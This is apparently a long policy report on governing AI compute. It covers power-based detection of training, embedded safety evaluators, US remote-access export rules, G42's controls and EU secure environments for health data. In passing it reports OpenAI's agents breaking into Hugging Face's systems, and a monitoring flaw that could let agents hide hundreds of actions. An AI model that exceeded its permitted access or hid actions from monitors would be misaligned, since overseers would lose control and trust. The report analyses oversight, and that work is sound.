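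Even if completed, the rule would not have covered the American companies that train many of the most capable models. It would have covered every foreign customer, however small, which drew objections on privacy and other grounds. Heim and colleagues would extend the checks to domestic customers, but only to those that use computing on a frontier scale.

### When the developer owns the machines

Checks on customers are of little use when an AI developer runs its own cloud. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so no outside company bills them for that computing or can cut it off. The cloud and AI divisions of such a company gain equally from fast progress, and Heim and colleagues think this gives them an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports. They have the same concern about close partnerships, such as those between Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic.

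They suggest several remedies, including direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and licences for operators. A register of chip sales would also help, because a regulator could compare the number of chips a company has bought with the number it declares.

The 2023 order made a modest start by requiring owners to report the existence and location of any computing cluster above 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. That threshold was too high to cover the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, which could train a model above the EU's threshold in a month.

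#### Measuring from outside

A regulator could also take its own measurements of a developer's machines. It could not rely on the chip readings that Rahman and Tajdari used, because those pass through software that the operator controls. The operator could invent readings or replay old ones from a harmless job. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need tamper-resistant hardware in this situation.

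In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 so that they didn't have to rely on the chip's own readings. From five-second recordings, they could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. After some improvements, the detector caught at least 98% of each. But they tested only one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to the building and would probably have to stay there.

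One meter on a whole facility would be much more practical. During training, chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second, and this rhythm shows in the power supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a technique from sonar to follow the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The adapted technique detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

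The best disguise the researchers found hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of disguised runs. In small-scale tests, a model trained with the disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much computing to learn equally well.

These results come from simulated power data and need confirming in a real data centre. In April 2026 Ansari knew of no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, so even a simulated one is progress. Other work with a similar pattern of power use can also set off the detector. A meter would be most useful for checking a developer's claim that a data centre runs only finished models, and it would add little if the developer admits to training there.

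#### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders have to work inside an AI company to learn what it is training and how safely. Several began doing this in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Developers also use models internally long before releasing them, and much of the risk depends on how the company monitors those models.

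Anthropic gave the nonprofit evaluator METR the widest access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

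OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one, a four-month project, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another, a six-week project. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out what each organisation will examine.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Some of the terms |
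|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI, July–August 2026 | The system that monitors OpenAI's agents | One researcher from each, accompanied on site |
| METR | Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control | Six people for four months |
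| METR | OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| Transluce | OpenAI, announced November 2026 | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |

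OpenAI's assessors can see much of what a cloud operator can't. Depending on the task, OpenAI gives them saved versions of models, source code, training data and access to the engineers responsible. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A cloud operator with only billing records and power readings would not have found these weaknesses.

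The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood published a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. METR has better terms at Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question the redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators start with fewer rights. SecureBio, which reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

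Critics say OpenAI's November programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

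*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge but welcomes it because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Its voluntary nature is also its main weakness as regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators and negotiate the terms with them, and none of the published arrangements appears to let an evaluator halt a training run. An independent cloud operator, by contrast, can stop a customer's work but knows little about it.

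The SAFE AI Act, a bill under discussion in the US Congress, would bring the two powers closer together by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. It would therefore cover developers that own all their machines. But it is a discussion draft with a single Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

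## Conditions attached to chips and rented computing

A law that puts evaluators inside American AI companies doesn't cover a foreign operator's data centre in Malaysia. To bind that operator, a government needs control over something the operator can't easily replace, and for the United States that is AI chips. In November 2026, it began to restrict which customers foreign data centres may serve using these chips. The attempt to supervise cloud computing across borders is ambitious, but it covers only customers from China and other listed countries, and lawyers question whether the government has the authority to impose all of the restrictions.

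### Why renting escaped the rules on selling

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them for the Commerce Department, can require a licence when someone sends a controlled chip abroad, sends it on to another country or transfers it within a foreign country. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they were for an entity with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

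A Chinese company therefore couldn't avoid the rule by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS confirmed this in May 2026 (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered entities worldwide*).

But the company could apparently rent the same chips. A customer in Shanghai can send code and data to a data centre in Malaysia and get the results back, while the chips stay with the Malaysian operator. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and calls it widely cited.

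Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its export controls on China, according to the National Law Review (2026). Data centres in these four countries rented computing power to Chinese customers, though some of the chips probably ended up in China.

### Earlier conditions on data centres

BIS had already tried to attach conditions to data centres. In 2024 it began letting foreign data centres apply to become "validated end users", which could receive chips under a standing approval. Export Compliance Daily (2024) listed conditions that BIS could impose, including new physical and digital security, a block on users who worked for suspect organisations, and on-site inspections by US officials. A data centre that accepted all of them would have been a controlled cloud in nearly every respect, supervised by a foreign government.

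The Biden administration expanded the scheme in January 2025 with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for allies and small orders, and restricted the export of some model weights. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes two kinds of validated data centre company. A "universal" company, from the United States or an allied country, could build almost anywhere with a single authorisation if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. A "national" company could build only in specified places and up to a specified size.

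Industry and partner countries protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the rule was never tested. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 and also abolished the validated data centre programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

In January 2026 BIS placed conditions on chip buyers inside China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters can apply to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to Chinese customers, and BIS decides case by case. The buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. This supervision is weak because it relies on an operator in a rival country to keep out users the United States distrusts, and US officials would find it hard to check compliance.

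These rules were also inconsistent. For most of 2026, a Chinese company could buy H200s only if the seller got a licence, but on BIS's earlier advice it could rent the newer B300 in Malaysia without one. The B300 is more than three times as powerful as the H200 by BIS's measure.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced a new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes their authorship as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

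BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still works by regulating chips. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from listed countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's power, added up here across all the chips concerned. "Knowing" includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS decides these applications case by case as well.

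The rule covers data centre operators because it defines a transfer broadly. Suppose a Malaysian data centre buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. No chip has moved or changed owners, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, so the operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that whoever holds the chips must get the licence, even if they took no part in the original sale. The rule does not exempt American companies' data centres abroad.

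BIS can also write to individual companies to tell them they need a licence for particular items and recipients. A regulator could use a power like this to stop a specific project without waiting for a new rule.

The one exemption is for computing that a customer uses only to rank or recommend products and content, as online shops and social media companies do. It excludes any system that generates new content, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. An operator would have trouble confirming from its own records that a customer qualifies.

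### How much computing the threshold allows

A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. The H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so its score is

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The score is the same with 8-bit numbers because the speed doubles while the number of bits halves. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a customer needs 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. The National Law Review calculated the equivalents for newer chips.

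| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Nvidia sells B300s in racks of 72, and four racks are enough.

TPP measures the computing power a customer can use at any moment. To find out what it could train, one has to add time and utilisation, as in the earlier formula for counting operations. If 758 H100s run for a year (31,536,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation, they perform

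758 × 9.895 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

In a year, the 758 H100s allowed under the American limit could perform just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. They would need more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. The American limit is therefore strict by comparison, and it amounts to only about 1/20,000 of the world's AI computing power. WilmerHale calls it "notably low" because the AI Diffusion Rule let a customer receive more than twice as much each year without a licence.

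A customer just below the limit, with 757 H100s, could still complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about 39 days. Ansari estimates that this might be enough for a very capable model if the model also does a lot of computing for each answer. The limit makes frontier training impractical at a single data centre, but customers can still adapt and run open models.

The obvious way round the limit is to rent 700 chips in each of several places. The rule partly addresses this by counting "linked data centres" as one. These are sites whose connections, which can be purely digital, let them work together, share resources and copy each other's data. But a customer could still rent from three unrelated operators and connect the machines with its own software. The sites might then count as linked, but the operators might not know about each other.

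The rule is also unclear about whether an operator must add up the chips rented by different customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If twenty unrelated Chinese companies each rent 40 H100s from one data centre, the total is 800 chips and exceeds the limit, although none of the companies could train anything near the frontier. The answer could determine whether a large cloud provider with thousands of small customers needs a licence.

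### Checking the customer's customers

The rule makes chip sellers do much of the supervising. A seller must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The seller must be able to show BIS what it learned. BIS included indirect ownership so that companies couldn't escape the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

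If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. A seller therefore can't protect itself by not asking, as it could under an ordinary knowledge test. The data centre also has a commercial reason to cooperate, because a seller that gets no answers has to apply for a licence or refuse to deliver.

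Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that even when a sale needs no licence, the supplier must warn the recipient that later serving listed-country companies above the threshold would require one.

The restriction can also depend on whom a data centre's customer serves, which most operators can't see. Suppose a Thai start-up rents 1,000 H100s to run a chatbot for a Chinese retailer. Although the start-up is Thai, the restriction applies if the seller or operator knows that it is training models for a listed-country company, or merely providing models to one. The operator can find out who owns the start-up, but it can't identify the retailer from bills or power readings, so it has to ask the start-up and rely on the answer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that data centres may have to rewrite their contracts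 to get this information, and that their customers may have to do the same with their own customers.

The presumption about silence does not help against a customer that lies. A front company with plausible papers and a non-Chinese owner would pass, at least until someone investigated. But operators would have to collect far more information than they do now, which investigators could later compare with other records.

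### Deadlines, five countries and a gap at home

Data centres that already serve listed-country customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A pending application isn't enough, and those without a licence by then "face future export restrictions". BIS didn't define the "significant volume" of computing that triggers this duty, although it presumably means the 12 million threshold. WilmerHale also notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. An operator that already has all its chips can't easily tell whether continuing to serve a Chinese customer would be illegal in itself or would only endanger its next delivery.

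The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion too high there. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. A supplier therefore needs a licence to send a Malaysian company chips that it could send to Microsoft in the same town without one. The reports will give BIS a partial record of where the chips went.

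The United States left a large gap on its own territory. Chips in an American data centre haven't been exported, and the National Law Review concludes that the rule doesn't cover computing rented from there. A Chinese company that loses its supplier in Malaysia could look for one in Texas. American authorities have more power over an operator in Texas than over one in Malaysia, but the Texas operator may not know that it has a Chinese customer, because the 2024 plan to make cloud companies identify foreign customers never took effect. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), guidance issued with the AI Diffusion Rule addressed a related case, warning American cloud companies to watch for diversion when they trained an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and then handed over the weights.

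### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS makes two legal claims, and the one about the past is harder to defend.

BIS claims that it may in future require a licence when a foreign data centre puts American chips to a forbidden use. The rule still formally controls the chip, which BIS clearly has the power to do, but in practice BIS is deciding who a Malaysian company may sell a service to. WilmerHale says this appears to expand the agency's power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and that it is unclear whether the act supports every part of the rule.

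That doubt is stronger because BIS had campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as a response to a perceived gap in the agency's authority. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. An opponent could ask in court why BIS needed the bill if existing law already allowed the rule.

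BIS claims that some remote use has been illegal since 2023, based on the words "for an entity" in the earlier rule. In its reading, a shipment was always "for" a Chinese company if that company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the data centre's main remote user, with more than half of the computing. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

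The older test and the new one cover different arrangements. If a Chinese company rents 400 of the 500 H100s in a small data centre, it stays below the new threshold of 12 million TPP but uses 80% of the computing, so the 2023 rule would apply. If it rents 1,000 of the 5,000 H100s in a larger data centre, it uses 20% of the computing but exceeds the new threshold.

"For an entity" is broader than "to an entity", and a data centre built for one Chinese customer arguably fits the phrase. But the National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule never expressly covered computing as a service, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past arrangements "contestable". BIS's claim is also hard to reconcile with what it said in May 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS then described supplying chips or services to cloud companies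 that train models for Chinese firms as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. If such training had already needed a licence whenever the Chinese firm was the main user, BIS would presumably have mentioned it.

### Why a foreign operator might obey

US export rules can apply to companies outside the United States. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay BIS a penalty of about $36 million for sending sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. Bosch had made the goods outside the United States and shipped them from abroad, but BIS could claim authority over them because its rules extend to some foreign products made with American technology. The same kind of rule covers advanced chips.

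However, Bosch had reported itself, and it has a large American business to protect. A small data centre company in Malaysia may have no such business, but it does need the next generation of chips. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same US approvals. An operator that expects to buy again in two years therefore has more reason to obey than one that plans to run its existing machines until they wear out.

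BIS also pressures the governments of countries where data centres operate. Those that tolerate evasion face threats of import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. This could persuade Malaysia, for example, to inspect data centres that American officials can't enter.

The American method needs much less international agreement than the scheme of Heim and colleagues, because one country can impose it through a product that everyone wants. Few other governments could copy it. The EU, for example, can make demands on foreign companies that want European customers, but it has little leverage over a data centre in Malaysia that serves only Asian customers.

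Strict conditions give foreign operators a reason to switch to Chinese chips sooner, and if those chips become good enough, the United States will lose much of its influence over these operators. Microsoft and Nvidia lobbied against the Biden administration's export rules by arguing that the rules would drive allies to Chinese suppliers.

The BIS rule restricts computing according to who the customer is, so a German or Indian company could rent 10,000 chips abroad to train a model on virus genetics without needing a licence under it. A government could in principle use the same kind of rule to require safety tests or reports on large training runs, but the operator would then have to know much more about the work, not just the customer's nationality.

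### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

The United Arab Emirates is the best example of how an operator works under such conditions. G42 is a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi in which Microsoft owns a minority stake. G42's cloud division, Core42, runs American chips under a set of controls it calls the Regulated Technology Environment.

Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, says the controls grew out of an assurance agreement between the two governments, and that the US government and Microsoft heavily influenced the design. In The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), he describes physical measures meant to prevent anyone from diverting the chips and "logical" ones that control who can get into the systems. He calls the controls "the gold standard", a phrase he attributes to the US State Department.

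In February 2026 G42 announced that it intended to go further. Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional committee that the company would voluntarily use cryptographic tracking and verify the identity of end users. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Helberg also said G42 had agreed to build a shared monitoring picture, which could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was misusing G42's clusters in the UAE. G42 would still run the machines and do the checking, and American officials would see the results.

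If the plan works as Helberg described, it would be closer to real supervision than anything in the November rule. A regulator in Washington could continuously watch how a foreign cluster is used, instead of relying on questionnaires from chip sellers as it does under the November rule. But in February this was only a plan, and the United States had approved chip sales to the UAE in late 2025, before G42 announced the plan. The first Nvidia shipments arrived by May 2026.

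In July the United States moved the UAE into the group of its closest export control partners. Advanced chips sent there still need a licence unless they go to a government agency or an approved company, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. Eight American companies are on the approved list, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. BIS approved G42 and Core42 for 270 days, until 6 April 2027.

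BIS cited the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion as a reason for the upgrade, but also its military partnership with the United States and its reaffirmed promises to invest in American data centres. The approval is therefore poor evidence that G42's controls passed a demanding technical test. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the risks to national security. BIS had also promised to look favourably on chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story republished by ChinaTechNews, reports that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company with ties to President Trump's family. A regulator with other interests in the operator's success may not look hard for violations.

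The public American rule lists who has approval and until when, but the statements of Al Kaissi and Helberg aren't enough to tell whether the controls work. Neither gave figures for customers refused, chips inspected or breaches found, and both had reasons to praise the arrangement, since Al Kaissi was selling the service and Helberg was defending the government's policy. To judge the controls, an outsider would need to know at least which records American officials receive, whether they can inspect the site without notice, and whether they have ever made Core42 cut off a customer.

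A data center's location creates a risk that customer checks cannot remove. Strikes hit two of Amazon's facilities in the UAE in March 2026, during the war with Iran, and Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there. A regulator that stores its records with a foreign operator could lose them in the same way.

The expiry date gives the United States more influence over G42 than a permanent approval would. To keep their status after 6 April, G42 and Core42 must either become "US companies" or apply to BIS for renewed approval. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition and didn't know whether it meant incorporating in an American state, selling a majority stake or something in between. If G42 became American-owned, Washington could give it orders without relying on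 chip approvals, and a foreign company would be running some of the UAE's most important computers.

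## Keeping data inside: training AI on health records

Export rules restrict who may use a chip, but they don't protect the data people process on it. The most developed rules for protecting that data come from health research. A secure processing environment is a controlled facility where approved people can analyse sensitive data but take away only results that someone has checked. From 2029, EU authorities will have to use such an environment when they give outsiders access to patient records for research, including for training AI.

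Health records should mostly stay inside the controlled cloud, but it is much less clear whether a model trained on them may leave. A dispute in England over a model called Foresight shows that people may object to the training even when nothing leaks.

### From permit to deletion

The European Health Data Space Regulation (European Union, 2025) sets rules for the secondary use of health data, meaning its use for something other than treating the patient, such as research, teaching or policymaking. Under Article 73, permit holders may access the data only through a secure processing environment. One permitted purpose is "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including AI systems, as part of health research that should benefit patients, professionals or health administrators.

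Suppose a company wants to train the treatment adviser from the earlier example on records from several hospitals. It would go through these steps:

1. The company applies to a health data access body, a public authority that each EU country must designate. It names the people who will see the data, explains what they want to do, and lists the tools and computing power they need.
2. The access body checks that the purpose is lawful, the data are necessary and the applicants are qualified. It then issues a permit for up to ten years, which it can extend once by up to ten more.
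3. The hospitals hand over the records. If anonymous data would be enough, the access body must provide only those. Otherwise it pseudonymises the records, replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes, and the company never gets the key.
4. The named people log in with individual accounts and train the model inside the environment, which keeps a log of what they do.
5. When they want to download something, the access body reviews it and may release only non-personal data.
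6. After the permit expires, the operator deletes the data within six months.

The access body normally has three months to decide, the hospitals have three months to deliver the data, and the access body has two more months to make it available. The company might therefore wait eight months to start work, or 14 if the access body uses both of its normal extensions.

By then the access body knows who will work on which data and why, which is much more than an ordinary cloud operator learns. It can revoke the permit, stop the work and exclude the company for up to five years. It can also fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for taking personal data out or trying to identify patients.

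This is close to what an AI regulator would want. But the access body has this power because it controls data the company can't easily get elsewhere. A developer that trains on public web pages doesn't need a permit, so a regulator has no access to withhold.

Article 73 binds only access bodies, and researchers may still get health data under other EU or national laws. The rule is therefore narrower than the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests when it describes the regulation as requiring all secondary use by outsiders to go through public or supervised infrastructure. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients' records probably doesn't need a permit, though it still has to follow general data protection law.

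### Who runs the environment, and from when

An access body can run the environment itself or have another organisation do it. A country can also designate a hospital as a "trusted" data holder, which lets the hospital run its own environment and assess applications, although the access body still decides on them. The European Commission can provide an environment for data from several countries.

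The regulator is therefore often the operator or directly in charge of it, which avoids the difficulty of enforcing rules on a distant company. But this creates another difficulty, because the access body has to police the company while also acting as its "processor" in data protection law, handling data on the company's behalf.

*Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 such environments that already exist in Europe, including six in Finland. All 15 give researchers a virtual desktop, which shows them the screen of a computer inside the facility. Using such an environment will become mandatory in stages.

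| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Countries must have named their access bodies, and the Commission must have set binding technical requirements for the environments |
| 26 March 2029 | Permits and secure environments become compulsory for access to most types of health data, including patient records |
| 26 March 2031 | The duties extend to genetic data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and data on social and environmental influences on health |
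| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join the cross-border network |

The Commission published a draft on that network in September 2026, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that follows EU law. As of December 2026, with less than four months left, it appears not to have published one on the environments. Some countries have started building anyway. HDAB-NL, the Dutch project to set up an access body, planned a first working version of its environment for August 2026.

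### What the 2026 specification requires

Until the Commission acts, the most detailed guide is the non-binding specification that Lehväslaiho and colleagues wrote for TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project that helps countries prepare for the regulation.

The specification derives 18 requirements from Article 73. Operators must identify users reliably, keep logs that show who did what, assess risks, and have both insiders and outsiders audit their security. The specification also requires operators of secure environments in general to encrypt data in storage and in transit, keep projects separate, and cut them off from the open internet. AI developers often download software as they work, so in such an environment they would have to bring it in through a controlled channel.

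Lehväslaiho and colleagues recommend, but do not require, that administrators have no access to the data, because users sometimes need an administrator's help. They also accept that no technical measure can fully stop an authorised user from noting down what is on the screen. A few handwritten notes could be a serious breach for the patients. But nobody could copy millions of records by hand, so the environment still prevents the theft of a whole training set.

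#### The dispute over activity logs

The regulation calls for logs of access and of "activities in the secure processing environment". Lehväslaiho and colleagues think that recording everything a user does would violate the user's privacy and produce huge amounts of data, and that graphical programs may leave no useful trace. As far as they know, very few existing services record everything. They would instead log access and transfers, and concentrate on checking what leaves the environment.

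Their objection is reasonable for a doctor who opens tables and draws charts, but weaker for AI training, because training runs from code that the operator could save with a list of the data it read. Those files would be small, and an inspector could learn from them much of what a cloud operator's bills leave out. If the Commission requires only access and transfer logs, access bodies will know what a company asked to do, but not whether it trained a different model with the same data.

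*From regulation to realisation* (Tauscher, Kari and Gersch, 2026) points to the same weakness. It presents an environment designed to meet the regulation and tests the design against typical cases. The design worked well for duties that could be turned into fixed steps, such as sending every result through a checkpoint, but enforcing the conditions of a permit and providing a complete audit trail remained open problems.

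#### Checking what leaves

The access body is responsible for reviewing downloads. Lehväslaiho and colleagues consider this straightforward for program code or totals from large registers, but "outright impossible" for complex mixtures of data. Users will also want to take out intermediate results, perhaps many times a week, and an access body would need experts in every field of health research to judge them all.

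They suggest training researchers to anonymise their own results, using software to catch obvious mistakes, and keeping a copy of everything that leaves so that reviewers can check it if a suspicion arises. This would save a lot of labour, but it fits poorly with a regulation that requires access bodies to review downloads so that no personal data get out. A later review can establish who was at fault, but only after the file has left.

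### The AI Act's isolated environment

The EU AI Act has a related rule for regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which a regulator supervises companies while they develop and test new AI systems. Article 59 lets a sandbox participant reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of several areas, including detecting and treating disease, and anonymous or synthetic data must be inadequate for the task.

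The participant must then keep the data in a separate, isolated and protected environment that only authorised people can access. It may not share personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside, and it must delete the personal data when its participation ends or the retention period expires. It must also keep logs of the processing while it takes part.

Article 59 resembles Article 73 of the health data regulation, but the prospective provider controls the environment, so the company developing the AI is its own operator. The regulator supervises the sandbox but doesn't control the company's access to the data. Article 59 therefore confines the data but with weaker supervision, and it applies only to companies that join a sandbox and want to reuse data in this way.

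The EU has since amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* highlights, among other changes, later deadlines for high-risk systems and wider permission to process sensitive data when looking for bias. The Commission's original proposal also sought broader use of sandboxes and an EU-level sandbox from 2028, according to a Council of the EU document. None of these changes removes the isolation requirement, which appears to be unchanged. But the wider permission lets developers use sensitive data to check for bias without joining a sandbox.

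### May the trained model leave?

When the company has trained its treatment adviser, it will want to take the weights out and sell the product to hospitals. Article 73 has no separate rule for models, so the access body can release the weights only if they count as non-personal data.

An AI treatment adviser would do little for patients if it could never leave the research facility. The EU evidently wants some AI products to come out of these environments, because access bodies must report how many AI applications people have developed with the data.

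Checking a model is much harder than checking a table. A reviewer can see that a table cell describes only three patients and refuse to release it. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, is a 14-gigabyte file in which no single number corresponds to a particular patient, so the reviewer has to find out what someone could learn about patients by using the model.

#### Memorisation

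A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can get the model to reproduce it exactly or almost exactly. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model trained on web pages. They generated a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some contained people's names and contact details, and some had appeared in only one training document.

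The result shows that a model can store details about one person that nobody meant it to learn. It doesn't mean that a third of GPT-2's output is copied, because the researchers chose passages that looked memorised.

In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, on hospital notes containing invented patient names, then tried to recover which names went with which illnesses. Simple methods recovered nothing meaningful, though the researchers warned that more sophisticated ones might. This is mildly reassuring for small models that fill in missing words, but it is little evidence about today's much larger models, which write long passages of text and tend to memorise more.

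#### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This can be harmful even if the model never reproduces a record. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they have HIV.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017) tested models trained on hospital records from Texas. They could tell with more than 70% accuracy whether a record had been used to train a model, compared with 50% for guessing.

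How alarming this is depends on how many people might have been in the data. Suppose a model's training data covered 10,000 people out of a million, and a test correctly classifies 70% of members and 70% of non-members. It would flag 7,000 members, but also 30% of the other 990,000 people:

7,000 ÷ (7,000 + 297,000) ≈ 2.3%

Only about one flag in 43 would be right, so the test would reveal little about a person picked at random. But the risk varies widely between patients. Someone with a rare disease or an unusual combination of treatments stands out more, and models are more likely to memorise unusual records. The health data regulation states that anonymised data on rare diseases, those affecting at most five people in 10,000, can still carry a risk of identification.

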